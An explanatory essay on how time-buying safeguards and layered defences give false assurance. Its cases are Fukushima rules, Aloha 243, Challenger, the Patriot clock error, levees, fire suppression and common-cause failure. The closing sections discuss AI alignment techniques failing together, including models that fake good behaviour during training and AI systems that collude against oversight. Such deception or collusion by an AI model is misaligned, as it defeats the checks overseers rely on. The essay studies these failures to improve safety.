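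The American rule would not have been adequate for such an event. The NRC notes that the rule assumed only one reactor on a site would lose power, but the tsunami struck several at once, and their crews had to share people and equipment. The power loss lasted nine days, so requiring plants to cope for 16 hours instead of eight would have made little difference. The crews needed a supply of power and water that could last as long as the repairs.

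In its notice *Station Blackout* (2012), the NRC began to consider changes. *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019) turned the main orders the NRC had issued after the accident into a general rule, 10 CFR 50.155. The rule (Code of Federal Regulations, *Mitigation of beyond-design-basis events*) requires operators to assume that the plant has lost all AC power and its normal access to the water or air that carries away its heat. They must be able to keep every reactor and spent fuel pool on the site cool, and to bring in outside help to continue the cooling "indefinitely" or until the plant can manage by itself.

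Under such a plan, each stage only has to last until the next one is ready. Batteries might run for eight hours while the crew takes six to connect portable generators, which leaves a margin of two hours. The fuel on site might last three days while a delivery takes one, which leaves a margin of two days. If a blocked road delayed the delivery by three days, the generators would run out of fuel a day before it arrived, even if the crew had connected them on time.

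The portable equipment can also fail together with the equipment it replaces. Operators must give it reasonable protection only against natural events as large as those the plant's original design assumed, so a larger flood could disable both the permanent and the portable generators. According to the NRC's *MBDBE final rule Regulatory Analysis*, the commissioners removed requirements on newly estimated hazards and on drills from a draft of the rule. The NRC's supporting guidance still covers drills, and the rule requires training. Power Magazine's *NRC Greenlights Final Rule Governing Nuclear Plant Mitigation of Severe Events* reports that the commissioners approved the final version by three votes to two. The rule is a clear improvement on a fixed number of hours, but it is weakest against a flood larger than the designers expected, which is what happened at Fukushima.

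### Cracks in aircraft

An airliner's fuselage stretches slightly each time the crew pressurises the cabin and relaxes after the flight. Over thousands of flights, small cracks form and grow. US rules began to require damage tolerance in 1978, according to the Federal Aviation Administration's *Boeing 737-200*. Under this approach, engineers accept that an aircraft will have cracks, calculate how fast they grow, and schedule inspections to find them before they become dangerous.

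Suppose inspectors can detect a crack once it is 2 mm long, and the structure may fail when the crack reaches 32 mm. If the crack doubles in length every 5,000 flights, it grows from 2 mm to 32 mm in four doublings, or 20,000 flights. Inspecting every 10,000 flights therefore gives inspectors two chances to find it. If each inspection finds 90% of cracks, and the two are independent, together they find 99%, because the chance of missing a crack twice is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%.

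When an inspector finds a crack, the aircraft is already in the hangar and the airline can repair it before the next flight, so the response time is zero flights. In the worst case, the crack becomes detectable just after an inspection. It is then nearly 8 mm long at the next inspection and nearly 32 mm long at the one after that, so the second chance to find it comes just before failure.

The result is sensitive to errors in any of the figures. The table assumes that a crack is equally likely to become detectable at any point between inspections.

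| Case | Flights available | Flights between inspections | Share of cracks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | 20,000 | 10,000 | 99% |
| Inspections twice as often | 20,000 | 5,000 | 99.99% |
| Inspections half as often | 20,000 | 20,000 | 90% |
| Crack doubles every 2,500 flights | 10,000 | 10,000 | 90% |
| Inspectors miss all cracks under 4 mm | 15,000 | 10,000 | 94.5% |

The assumption that inspections are independent matters as much as the numbers. If one crack in ten lies where the instrument cannot detect it, each inspection may still find 90% of all cracks, but the second will find none that the first missed. More frequent inspections with the same instrument would not raise the total above 90%.

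On 28 April 1988 an 18-foot section of the upper fuselage tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 at 24,000 feet over Hawaii. A flight attendant was swept out and died, and eight people were seriously injured, but the crew landed with everyone else on board. The aircraft had made 89,680 flights. *Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711*, the report by US accident investigators at the NTSB, gives the probable cause as the failure of the airline's maintenance programme to detect loose bonding and fatigue damage in a joint.

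Cracks in a pressurised fuselage grow mainly with the number of flights, and by that measure Aloha inspected less often than Boeing intended. The airline carried out its heaviest inspection every 15,000 flight-hours, whereas Boeing recommended 20,000, but Aloha's short trips between islands meant about twice as many flights per hour as Boeing had assumed. At the accident aircraft's average of 2.5 flights an hour, 15,000 hours comes to about 38,000 flights. At half that rate, Boeing's 20,000 hours comes to about 25,000. Lengthening the interval by a similar proportion in the worked example, from 10,000 flights to 15,000, would cut the share of cracks found from 99% to 93%.

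The cracks also grew differently from a single crack. On early 737s, adhesive was supposed to carry the load where two skin panels overlapped. Where it came loose, the rivets took the load instead, and small cracks started at many neighbouring rivet holes. According to the FAA account, such cracks are hard to detect and can join suddenly into one long crack. An inspector who found several 5 mm cracks and expected each to grow slowly by itself could think thousands of flights were left when there were very few.

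Boeing's second safeguard was a set of straps that should have stopped a long crack, so that the skin would flap open and release the pressure safely. Engineers expected such damage to be obvious, so they left this skin out of a special inspection programme for older aircraft. Several tests and the fleet's record seemed to support this view. But airlines had reported since 1974 that straps were coming unstuck, so poor bonding could weaken both the joint and the straps meant to limit its failure.

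Before the accident, Aloha had found a 7.5-inch crack along the same joint on another of its 737s, according to *B732, en-route, Maui Hawaii, 1988*, which quotes the investigators' report. In 1987 Boeing recommended inspecting all such joints, but the FAA required this only for the two it thought most likely to crack, which did not include the one that failed. Investigators later found cracks in a joint that had supposedly had its compulsory inspection, and concluded that the required instrument would have revealed them at the time. Records were too poor to establish whether staff had misused the instrument or not used it. A passenger had also seen a crack as she boarded, but she didn't tell the crew.

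After the accident, the FAA required manufacturers to show, with full-scale fatigue tests, that widespread cracking will not occur within an aircraft's intended life. Such a test can reveal cracks joining up, which a calculation for a single crack cannot. The investigators had also criticised the lack of a "terminating action", a permanent repair that removes the need to keep inspecting for a defect. Boeing had redesigned the joint for new aircraft in 1972, but older ones kept flying with the original design. In 2002 the FAA ordered airlines to replace parts of the skin at these joints, which removed the cause of the cracks in those parts.

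### What makes a stated delay reliable

In all three fields, whether the delay is measured in minutes, hours or flights, the figure is reliable only if it comes with a purpose, a test, the conditions under which it holds, and a plan for when the time runs out.

How long a delay must last depends on who will use the time and for what. Thirty minutes may be plenty for people to walk out of a building but far too little for a fire to burn itself out. If the purpose changes, for example because residents who used to leave must now wait for rescue, the old figure no longer applies.

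A test should reproduce as closely as possible the way the safeguard will fail in use. A furnace test can compare two walls well but predicts the course of a real fire badly. Full-scale fatigue tests come closer to real use because they strain whole structures through many simulated flights. Where a full test would be too dangerous, as with a reactor, engineers can test the parts and people's response times, but they need a larger margin for whatever the analysis leaves out.

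The conditions need checking again whenever something changes. Grenfell's walls were much the same in 2017 as in 1974, but new cladding let fire spread around them. Aloha's aircraft came with no warning that an hour of island flying would age them twice as much as an ordinary hour. A rating should list the changes that would invalidate it, such as new cladding or a different flight schedule, and someone should be responsible for watching for them.

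The plan for when time runs out needs a trigger that people agree on beforehand, because a crew may be slow to accept during an emergency that its main safeguard has failed. For a tower block, the trigger could be a report of fire in a second flat. At Grenfell, that would have started the evacuation at about 01.30, if the brigade had also had a way to tell the residents.

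## How does a delay turn into false assurance?

People can come to rely too much on a delay even when engineers have rated it carefully, with a test, a list of conditions and a plan for when it ends. They may take the lack of failures so far as proof of a safety margin, not know how long the measure lasts, or move more people and property behind it. A measure can also stop so many small failures that nobody prepares for a large one.

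### Damage that did no harm last time

NASA's space shuttle used two solid-fuel boosters at launch, each built from steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, and putty was supposed to keep hot gas away from them. *An Accident Rooted in History*, a chapter of the 1986 report by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, says that neither NASA nor the manufacturer, Thiokol, expected the gas to touch the rings. After the second flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that gas had eroded one of the rings to a depth of 0.053 inches.

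NASA kept flying, and after more erosion in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches from a ring. A laboratory test showed that a ring missing 0.095 inches would still seal. NASA accepted this margin of about 5% and recorded that the problem did not need to hold up future launches. The ring had become a delay measure, and Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, described some of the later damage as a race between the ring sealing the joint and the gas eroding the ring.

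The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission and wrote *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to its report. The appendix describes how officials judged whether it was safe to launch the shuttle Challenger after a flight in January 1985 on which gas had eroded a ring to a depth of a third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when engineers cut it to a depth of one full radius, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three".

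Feynman objected that this was a strange use of the term "safety factor". If engineers design a bridge to carry three times its expected load without damage, the factor of three allows for heavier traffic or flaws in the steel. If the expected load cracks a beam a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, because the design did not allow for any crack. A safety factor compares what a part can withstand with the worst it is expected to face, but the officials had used the worst erosion they had seen so far. Nobody understood why erosion varied from flight to flight, so it could be three times as deep on the next one.

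Thiokol's mathematical model of the erosion did not provide that understanding. Engineers had fitted a curve to widely scattered data, with some points at twice the predicted value and others at half. Feynman concluded that erosion of twice the prediction would be unsurprising for that reason alone. On a flight in April 1985, gas eroded a ring in a booster's nozzle joint by 0.171 inches, nearly double the supposed maximum of 0.090. The maximum applied only if the ring sealed, and this one never did. NASA's booster manager imposed a formal constraint on launches and then waived it for every later flight.

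Before Challenger's last flight, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. Feynman reports that engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Twenty-four flights in a row would succeed about 79% of the time at the engineers' figure and almost always at the managers' figure, so the clean record was very weak evidence of who was right. The damaged O-rings were much better evidence, because they showed that the joint was not working as its designers had intended.

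Feynman found that NASA had also relaxed its standards for the shuttle's main engines. The original rule required two samples of a part to run without failure for twice as long as NASA planned to use it. When some turbine blades cracked after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA made that the limit for those blades. Officials defended the limit by citing one turbine that had run for 3,800 seconds without cracks, since half of that time, 1,900 seconds, was still above the limit. But two other turbines that ran at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them. If NASA had applied the factor of two to the blades that cracked early, the limit would have been under 690 seconds.

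Managers could have discovered the danger to Challenger's O-rings from records they already had. The night before the launch, they looked only at the temperatures of flights with O-ring damage and saw no pattern, since damage had occurred at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F. The Presidential Commission included the undamaged flights and found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300.

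Another possible explanation is a leak test, whose pressure NASA had raised shortly before the first of those cold flights. The test blew holes in the putty that let gas reach the rings. But cold still stands out among the 15 flights whose joints between segments were tested at the higher pressure. All four cold flights had damage in those joints, compared with two of the 11 warmer ones.

Thiokol also had direct evidence that the rings sealed less well in the cold. In a 1985 bench test, engineers squeezed a ring between metal plates and then moved the plates apart, as happens in the joint at ignition. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it still had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. In flight, the backup ring would seal reliably only within the first 0.17 seconds after ignition.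 On 28 January 1986, with the joints at about 31°F, one of them leaked and Challenger broke apart, killing all seven people on board.

In April 1985, the main ring failed to seal. The backup ring held, although the gas eroded it by 0.032 inches, and it may well have saved the crew. But the backup had been needed, so its success was a reason to stop flying until the joint was fixed.

### A warning without a number

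NASA's managers misread evidence about a margin that nobody had properly measured. In the 1991 Gulf War, the US Army had a measurement it could have used to calculate how long a safeguard would last, but it didn't do so or give its crews a time limit.

A Patriot battery uses radar, a computer and guided missiles to shoot down aircraft and missiles. On 25 February 1991, the battery protecting an air base at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an incoming Iraqi Scud missile and never fired. The Scud hit a US Army barracks, killing 28 soldiers and wounding 97 people, the latter figure according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, traced the failure to a clock error.

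When the radar detects a missile, the computer uses the missile's speed and the time of detection to predict where it will be next. It then searches only the range gate, a small region around that point. If the missile is outside the gate, the computer filters it out and the battery does not fire.

The system's clock counted time in whole tenths of a second. To predict a position, the computer had to convert that count to seconds by multiplying it by one tenth. One tenth has endless digits in binary, as one third does in decimal. The computer could store numbers only to 24 bits, so it cut the digits short and lost about 0.000000095 seconds on each tick.

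An error this small matters only because it accumulates. The clock ticks 3.6 million times in 100 hours, so the error grows to about 0.34 seconds. A missile travelling at 2,000 metres per second, the speed GAO's figures imply, covers nearly 700 metres in 0.34 seconds.

| Hours since restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
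| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. This postponed the failure but left the faulty conversion in place.

On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. Officials at the Patriot project office said that the system would lose a Scud at a shift of 50%. The shift grows in proportion to time, so the system would lose its target after about 20 hours.

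Nobody at the project office used the data to work this out. The Patriot was designed to move around Europe and run for only a few hours in one place, and officials assumed that crews in the Gulf were not running it for much longer. The office corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February it told crews that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and that new software was coming, but it did not specify how long a "very long" run was.

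By the time of the attack, the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, so its crew must have last restarted it around the day of that message. If the message had included an instruction to restart every eight hours, the crew would have restarted the battery about a dozen times before the Scud arrived. The shift would never have passed 20%, and the restarts would have taken at most four and a half minutes a day. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack, because the Army had needed time to arrange wartime transport.

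An endurance test before the war would have exposed the fault, and the Army ran one afterwards. During the war, the Army would have needed only to ask each battery how long its system had been on. GAO notes that batteries generally stood in fixed positions, so there was good reason to doubt that they were being shut down every few hours. US commanders chose not to attach external data recorders, fearing they might shut the system down. Israeli commanders did use them, and the Army's warning came from the data they collected.

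For several hours after each restart, the clock error was small enough for the battery to track a Scud. Tracking gave the battery a chance to fire, though it did not guarantee a hit. Regular restarts would have been a good temporary measure until the new software arrived.

### Building behind the levee

The Patriot's protection weakened as its clock ran. A safeguard can also keep working as designed while the damage that would follow its failure grows. A levee, an embankment that keeps a river off low-lying land, prevents most floods there. This makes the land more attractive to build on, so a flood that does get over the levee damages more houses. Geographers call this the levee effect.

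The idea is usually traced to the geographer Gilbert White. In *Human Adjustment to Floods* (1945), he wrote that floods are "acts of God," but that "flood losses are largely acts of man." He argued that the danger of flooding had changed little in most places, but people had moved into the paths of rivers. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers credits his work with showing that flood defences can increase the damage when unsuspecting people build on the land behind them.

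White thought a levee could be a wise adjustment to floods. His example was New Orleans, where people went about their business behind a levee with the river high above the streets. But he complained that engineers asked only whether protecting a piece of land was worth the cost, when they could also have considered moving buildings, changing how people used the land, or preparing shops and homes for flooding.

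It is hard to establish whether levees lead people to build more behind them, because governments tend to build levees where towns are already growing. Georgic and Klaiber (2022), in *A Flood of Construction*, compared the change in house building after new levees were built with the change in areas without levees. They found that new levees raised the rate of residential development by more than 50%. The effect lasted for decades but weakened over time.

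A simple example shows how an increase of that size affects flood losses. Suppose a town of 100 houses has a 10% chance of flooding each year, and a levee cuts this to 1%. The town grows by 3% a year with the levee, but would grow by 2% without it. After 30 years, it has 243 houses with the levee, compared with 181 without it. A flood that gets over the levee damages all 243, so the worst case is about a third larger. But the average loss is then 2.4 houses a year, compared with 18 without the levee.

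At those growth rates, it would take about 236 years for the extra houses to cancel out the reduction in average losses. If the levee only halved the chance of a flood, it would take about 71 years. It would happen sooner if people behind the levee stopped preparing for floods, because each flooded house would then suffer more damage. Even so, a 50% rise in the rate of building doesn't by itself mean that a levee does more harm than good.

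Building behind a levee can also be a sensible use of the protection. A family might know it faces a 1% chance of flooding each year, insure its house and move in for a better job, just as the boat crew sails somewhat further out because it knows how long its pump will last. The family has false assurance if it thinks the river can no longer reach it, but figures on building don't distinguish between the two cases.

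*Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2023) covers thousands of American levee systems and about 70 years of land-use records. After a levee was built, towns expanded faster on the protected land than in the surrounding county. The effect was stronger in the central and western United States, but it changed over time, and the researchers suggest that floodplain building laws and regulations may have gradually reversed it. They acknowledge that they measured the growth of towns, not of flood risk.

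Some evidence suggests that the economic benefits of development near water are large. Insurance Journal's *Flooding Control Costs Are Outweighed by Regional Economic Benefits, Study Finds* (2010) reports that Ezra Boyd, a graduate student at Louisiana State University, concluded in 2010 that these gains exceed the losses from flood risk. Counties with levees or similar defences made up 28% of American counties but had 55% of the population. This is weak evidence about the effects of levees, since cities grew up along rivers long before anyone protected them, and a levee advocacy group, Levees.org, commissioned the study.

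The benefit is easier to see in a single town. Scientific American's *Levees and the illusion of Flood Control* describes Winona, a Mississippi River town of about 25,000 people. After the river reached 20.77 feet in 1965, the town built an 11-mile levee to withstand a river level of 22 feet. In 2001 the river reached 20.07 feet, its second-highest level in 81 years of records, and flooded only a small area of parkland outside the levee. Winona still needs a plan for a river above 22 feet, but the levee clearly protected it from a serious flood.

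A town can detect the levee effect early by comparing the number of new houses on protected land with the number on similar land elsewhere. It should also ask residents whether they know their homes can still flood, and whether they have kept their insurance and evacuation plans. If the number of houses grows while those preparations lapse, people are probably treating a lower chance of flooding as no chance.

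### Do people always use up their protection?

People often cite the levee effect as an example of risk compensation, the idea that people who feel safer generally take more risks. In its strong form, the idea implies that these added risks cancel the entire benefit of a safety measure. Cars are a good test because governments have required many safety devices and keep records of deaths.

The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known case for the strong form in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been about 20% higher without the safety devices US law required in cars. Peltzman used trends from before the rules to predict how many people would have died without them, and compared this with the number who did die. He concluded that the rules had not reduced road deaths. His figures over time suggested that fewer people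 had died inside cars but more pedestrians had been killed, as one would expect if protected drivers had become less careful.

Pedestrian deaths are a useful test because a seat belt cannot protect someone outside the car. Suppose belts halve a driver's chance of dying in a crash. Drivers would have to crash twice as often to cancel that benefit completely. If they did, and crashes with pedestrians rose by the same proportion, pedestrian deaths would also double, and the increase would be easy to notice.

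A weakness of Peltzman's method was that his answer depended on his prediction of what would have happened without the rules. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav made a better comparison in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003). American states had made belts compulsory at different times, so they could compare changes in belt use and deaths across states. They found that wearing belts reduced deaths overall, although by less than the federal road safety agency had estimated, and saw no significant evidence that belts made people drive more carelessly.

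Their study gives better evidence about seat belts, but it doesn't settle the question for every safety measure. Peltzman studied a whole package of devices, and a result that is not statistically significant doesn't rule out a small effect. The two studies differ mainly on whether compensation cancels the benefit, and the evidence from seat belts is against Peltzman on that question.

Later reviews also reject the strong form. In *Risky Business* (2000), James Hedlund concluded that people compensate for some safety measures but not others. They are more likely to compensate if they notice the measure, if it changes how an activity feels, if they have something to gain by taking more risk, and if nobody controls what they do. Esmaeilikia and colleagues (2019) reviewed 23 studies of whether cyclists take more risks when they wear helmets. Eighteen found no support for the idea, three had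 mixed results, and two supported it.

Hedlund's conditions help explain why levees seem to change behaviour more than seat belts do. A levee is easy to see, it keeps the land dry for years, and landowners can make money by building behind it. A driver wearing a belt gains little by driving less carefully, and may hardly notice the belt after a few minutes. The conditions also fit Ding and colleagues' suggestion that regulation has weakened the levee effect, since building rules limit how far people can act on their sense of safety.

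Anyone introducing a safeguard can therefore check for risk compensation instead of assuming it, by recording how people behave before and after and looking for harm to those the safeguard does not protect. If drivers go no faster and pedestrian deaths stay level, there is little reason to think that drivers are offsetting the protection by taking more risks.

### Small fires and large ones

A safeguard can also make a later failure bigger without anyone becoming more careless. In many forests, mild fires occasionally burn away dead wood and undergrowth. If firefighters put them all out, this fuel builds up and later fires can burn more fiercely. Foresters call this the fire suppression paradox. Suppose a forest gains a tonne of dead wood per hectare each year. If a mild fire clears it every ten years, the fuel never exceeds ten tonnes per hectare. After 50 years without a fire, it would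 reach 50 tonnes, or somewhat less if some of it rots.

*Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change* (Kreider, Higuera and colleagues, 2024) describes a different effect, called the suppression bias. Firefighters can usually put out mild fires but not the most intense ones, so the fires that escape them are mostly severe. This happens at once, even if no extra fuel builds up. In the University of Montana's *New UM Study Reveals Unintended Consequences of Fire Suppression* (2024), Kreider stresses that the suppression bias is separate from the known problem of fuel buildup.

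Here is an invented example of the bias. Suppose 90 mild fires would burn 10 hectares each and ten severe fires would burn 100 hectares each. Left alone, they burn 1,900 hectares, 1,000 of them (53%) severely. Now suppose firefighters put out 80 of the mild fires and one of the severe ones before they spread. The remaining fires burn 1,000 hectares, 900 of them (90%) severely. A burned hectare is now more likely to have burned severely, even though the total area burned severely has fallen from 1,000 hectares to 900.

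This effect is hard to measure in real forests because firefighters intervene almost everywhere, leaving little untouched forest for comparison. Kreider and colleagues therefore used a computer simulation. They generated 1,000 fires at a time, each with its own starting day, wind and moisture, and ran every fire under five policies. One policy left fires alone. Under three others, firefighters attacked every fire after one, two or four hours, and put out mild fires more easily than intense ones. Under the fifth, which the researchers call progressive suppression, firefighters let mild fires spread and concentrated on more intense ones, up to the limit of what they can control.

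The researchers varied either the dryness of the forest or the amount of fuel over a range equal to 240 years of change, and repeated everything 40 times. This produced about 5 million simulated fires for each variable. Each fire faced the same weather under every policy, so any difference in results between policies came from the firefighting.

| Result | No suppression | Maximum suppression | Progressive suppression |
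|---|---|---|---|
| Average severity as the forest gets drier (scale of 0 to 3) | baseline | 0.21 higher | 0.04 lower |
| Average severity as fuel increases (scale of 0 to 3) | baseline | 0.22 higher | 0.03 lower |
| Time for burned area to double as the forest gets drier | 39 years | 14 years | 44 years |
| Time for burned area to double as fuel increases | 94 years | 19 years | 133 years |

Under maximum suppression, fires were as severe on average as unsuppressed fires would be after another 102 years of climate change. The share of each fire that burned at high severity was more than double what it was without suppression. The largest 1% of fires accounted for 91% of the burned area, compared with 4% without suppression.

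Although the burned area doubled faster under maximum suppression, the total area burned was smaller, so the faster growth starts from a much smaller figure. In the simulation, firefighters can only reduce the area a fire burns, so the total with suppression can approach the total without it but never exceed it. People used to little fire would see the burned area rise quickly and might find it harder to adapt, but in the model they would still see less fire than if nobody had fought it.

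Suppression could increase the total area burned only through something the model leaves out, such as fuel that builds up because of earlier firefighting. Kreider and colleagues tested different amounts of fuel but treated every fire as independent of those before it, so their study doesn't test whether putting out small fires today causes a larger one later. They say that including this effect would probably make heavy suppression look worse. People make a similar argument about AI safeguards, where it also matters whether stopping small failures helps cause a large one or only removes the small ones while the large ones still happen.

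The direction of the suppression bias follows almost directly from the well-supported assumption that mild fires are easier to put out. The simulation is more useful for estimating the size of the bias, but that estimate depends on a high-emissions climate scenario and a simplified landscape with an even slope, continuous fuel and no firebreaks. The results resemble American records in one respect. *The fire suppression bias* reports that the US Forest Service stops nearly 99% of fires before they reach 300 acres, and that the remaining 1% account for 98% of the area burned.

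A success rate can therefore give false assurance. An agency that reports stopping 99% of fires appears to have nearly solved the problem, yet almost all the burning comes from the other 1%. To see the danger beforehand, the agency would have to measure how much fuel is building up and how severely the escaped fires burn. It could then compare those fires with fires in protected areas, where firefighters intervene less. Kreider and colleagues cite studies that found less severe and more varied fires there.

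Fighting fires can still do a lot of good. *How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes*, a simulation of Mediterranean landscapes, found that strong active firefighting cut the burned area by up to about 89%, with little difference between climate scenarios. Kreider and colleagues accept that firefighters may have to put out every fire near houses, but they recommend allowing more mild fires where it is safe and lighting some deliberately, which would mean more frequent light smoke. In their simulation, progressive suppression made fires only as severe as unsuppressed fires had been 14 to 17 years earlier, which they describe as a way to "buy time" for people and forests to adapt.

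## Do several partial safeguards add up to a reliable one?

People often back up a safeguard that can fail with others, an approach called defence in depth. Suppose a leaking boat carries three pumps, any one of which can keep it afloat until it reaches harbour, and each pump fails to start 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three pumps fail together 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). The three pumps would then protect the boat better than a single pump that fails 1% of the time.

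Now suppose all three pumps run off one battery, which is flat 1% of the time, and each pump also has its own faults 9% of the time. Each pump still fails about 10% of the time, so testing any one of them would reveal no difference. But all three now fail together about 1.1% of the time, which is about 11 times as often as with independent pumps. The flat battery accounts for 1%, and separate faults in all three pumps at once account for about 0.07% (0.09³).

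The flat battery is a common-cause failure, like the tsunami that flooded most of the generators at Fukushima. Reliability engineers estimate the effect of such causes with the beta-factor model, in which β is the share of each safeguard's failures that come from a shared cause. If n safeguards each fail with probability q, the chance that they all fail is approximately

βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ

The first term is the chance that the shared cause disables every safeguard at once. It doesn't depend on n, so adding safeguards cannot reduce it. On the boat, q and β are both 10%.

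| Number of pumps | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.00% |

A fourth pump cuts the chance of total failure by only about 6%. Maintaining the battery so that it is flat half as often nearly halves that chance. If the boat springs a leak once a year, three independent pumps would keep it afloat for an average of 1,000 years. With the shared battery, the average is about 93 years, and adding pumps could never raise it above 100.

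The model is crude, because a real shared cause may disable only two of three pumps. Engineers also need records of past failures to estimate β. Rausand and Lundteigen write in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that the nuclear industry has led the development of these methods, beginning with a reactor safety study in 1975. The NRC has found that when a plant has a fault, a substantial part of the risk often comes from the possibility that the same fault affects its backup equipment.

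### Which safeguards count as separate layers

Chemical plants use a procedure called layer of protection analysis to decide which safeguards' failure probabilities can be multiplied together. *LOPA*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, lists three tests a safeguard must pass. It must be effective, meaning that it prevents the harm when it works as designed. It must be independent of whatever started the problem and of the parts of other layers. It must also be auditable, so that someone can check it.

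Analysts apply the tests to one cause and one consequence at a time. Suppose the sensor that controls how a tank fills sticks once in ten years. The plant has an alarm that warns an operator and a shut-off valve with its own sensor, and each fails one time in ten. If both safeguards count, the tank overflows once in 1,000 years. But if the alarm uses the stuck sensor, it won't sound, so only the valve counts and the tank overflows once in 100 years.

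If the tank overfills because an inlet valve leaks, the alarm's sensor still works, so the alarm does count as a layer of protection. Primatech, a safety consultancy, makes this point about safeguards in general and warns that analysts often misjudge which ones qualify.

If an AI company trains a model to refuse dangerous requests and has a second copy check the answers, it faces the same problem as the plant with the shared sensor. When one copy mistakes a dangerous request for a harmless one, the other probably will too. The check may still catch some mistakes, but the company cannot multiply the two failure rates to get the combined rate.

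### Alignment techniques with the same weaknesses

Alignment techniques aim to make AI systems behave as people intend. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) ask how far these techniques would fail under the same conditions. They begin with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together one time in 10 billion. If the failures always coincide, all ten fail together 10% of the time, and nine of the techniques add nothing. Even if only a tenth of the failures have a shared cause, the beta-factor model puts the chance of all ten failing together at 1%.

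Dung and Mai compare seven techniques. Three of them fit easily into the way companies already train models:

- In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answer they prefer more likely.
- In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI system does the rating, following written principles.
- In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable system, in the hope that it will perform better than its supervisor.

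The other four depart further from current practice or work differently:

- In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge.
- In representation engineering, researchers find patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and then strengthen or weaken them.
- In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AI systems, trains a stronger system on the combined result, and repeats the process.
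- Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict but would not pursue goals of its own.

The paper considers seven conditions for each technique and uses published research to assess whether the technique has a non-negligible chance of failing under each one. RLHF, for instance, could fail if AI systems become extremely capable, because people cannot accurately rate answers they don't understand. It is not vulnerable to collusion between AI systems, because people provide the ratings.

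| Condition | Techniques prone to fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost of safety | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI | Debate |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Systems learn early in training to fake good behaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | – |
| AI systems collude with each other | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
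| Training on a narrow bad task causes broad misbehaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | – |
| Checking work is not much easier than doing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | – |
| Systems generalise dangerously from alignment training | All except Scientist AI | – |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation share five of the seven weaknesses. According to Dung and Mai, this is because all three adjust a model that has already learned most of its abilities from a huge body of data, and all three depend on someone being able to judge the model's work. A company that used all three would therefore have fewer separate layers of protection than it appeared to have.

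Dung and Mai stress that their judgements are tentative, and their text and table sometimes disagree. For example, they write that systems trained by iterated amplification may deceive or collude, but their table shows neither problem for that technique. Small differences between techniques therefore mean little, but the overlap among the three cheap ones is large enough that changing a few entries would not eliminate it.

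You also can't tell from a shared weakness how often techniques fail together. Suppose three techniques fail only under one condition, which arises 20% of the time. When it does, each fails half the time, independently of the others. Each then fails 10% of the time overall, and all three fail together 2.5% of the time. If the condition instead arises 10% of the time and always defeats all three, each still fails 10% of the time overall, but all three fail together 10% of the time. Both cases would look the same in the table.

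Dung and Mai recommend that researchers often favour techniques whose failures don't overlap with those of existing ones, even if the new techniques are individually less reliable. Suppose an existing technique fails 10% of the time. If a second technique fails only 5% of the time, but four-fifths of its failures coincide with the first's, there is a 4% chance that both fail. If the second technique instead fails 20% of the time, but independently of the first, the chance that both fail is only 2%.

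They suggest that publicly funded projects pursue Scientist AI and iterated amplification, because competing private companies are unlikely to accept the cost. They think Scientist AI is the more practical of the two, since it doesn't need people to break down every task. They also call for research on how behaviour carries over from training to new situations, and for political action to make developers more willing to pay for safety. If the available techniques do fail together, they argue, developers should be more cautious with systems that could cause a catastrophe.

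They suggest that AI companies are well placed to find out whether debate can become part of ordinary training, with representation engineering as a further layer. The two techniques share only one weakness in the table, dangerous generalisation, but under five of the seven conditions one of them is prone to fail, leaving only the other. A developer who wanted two working layers under each condition would need more techniques with different weaknesses.

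The analysis leaves out monitoring, safety testing and other measures that limit harm from a badly aligned system. Dung and Mai think these measures are promising additions because they work so differently from the techniques in the table.

### Layers on present AI systems

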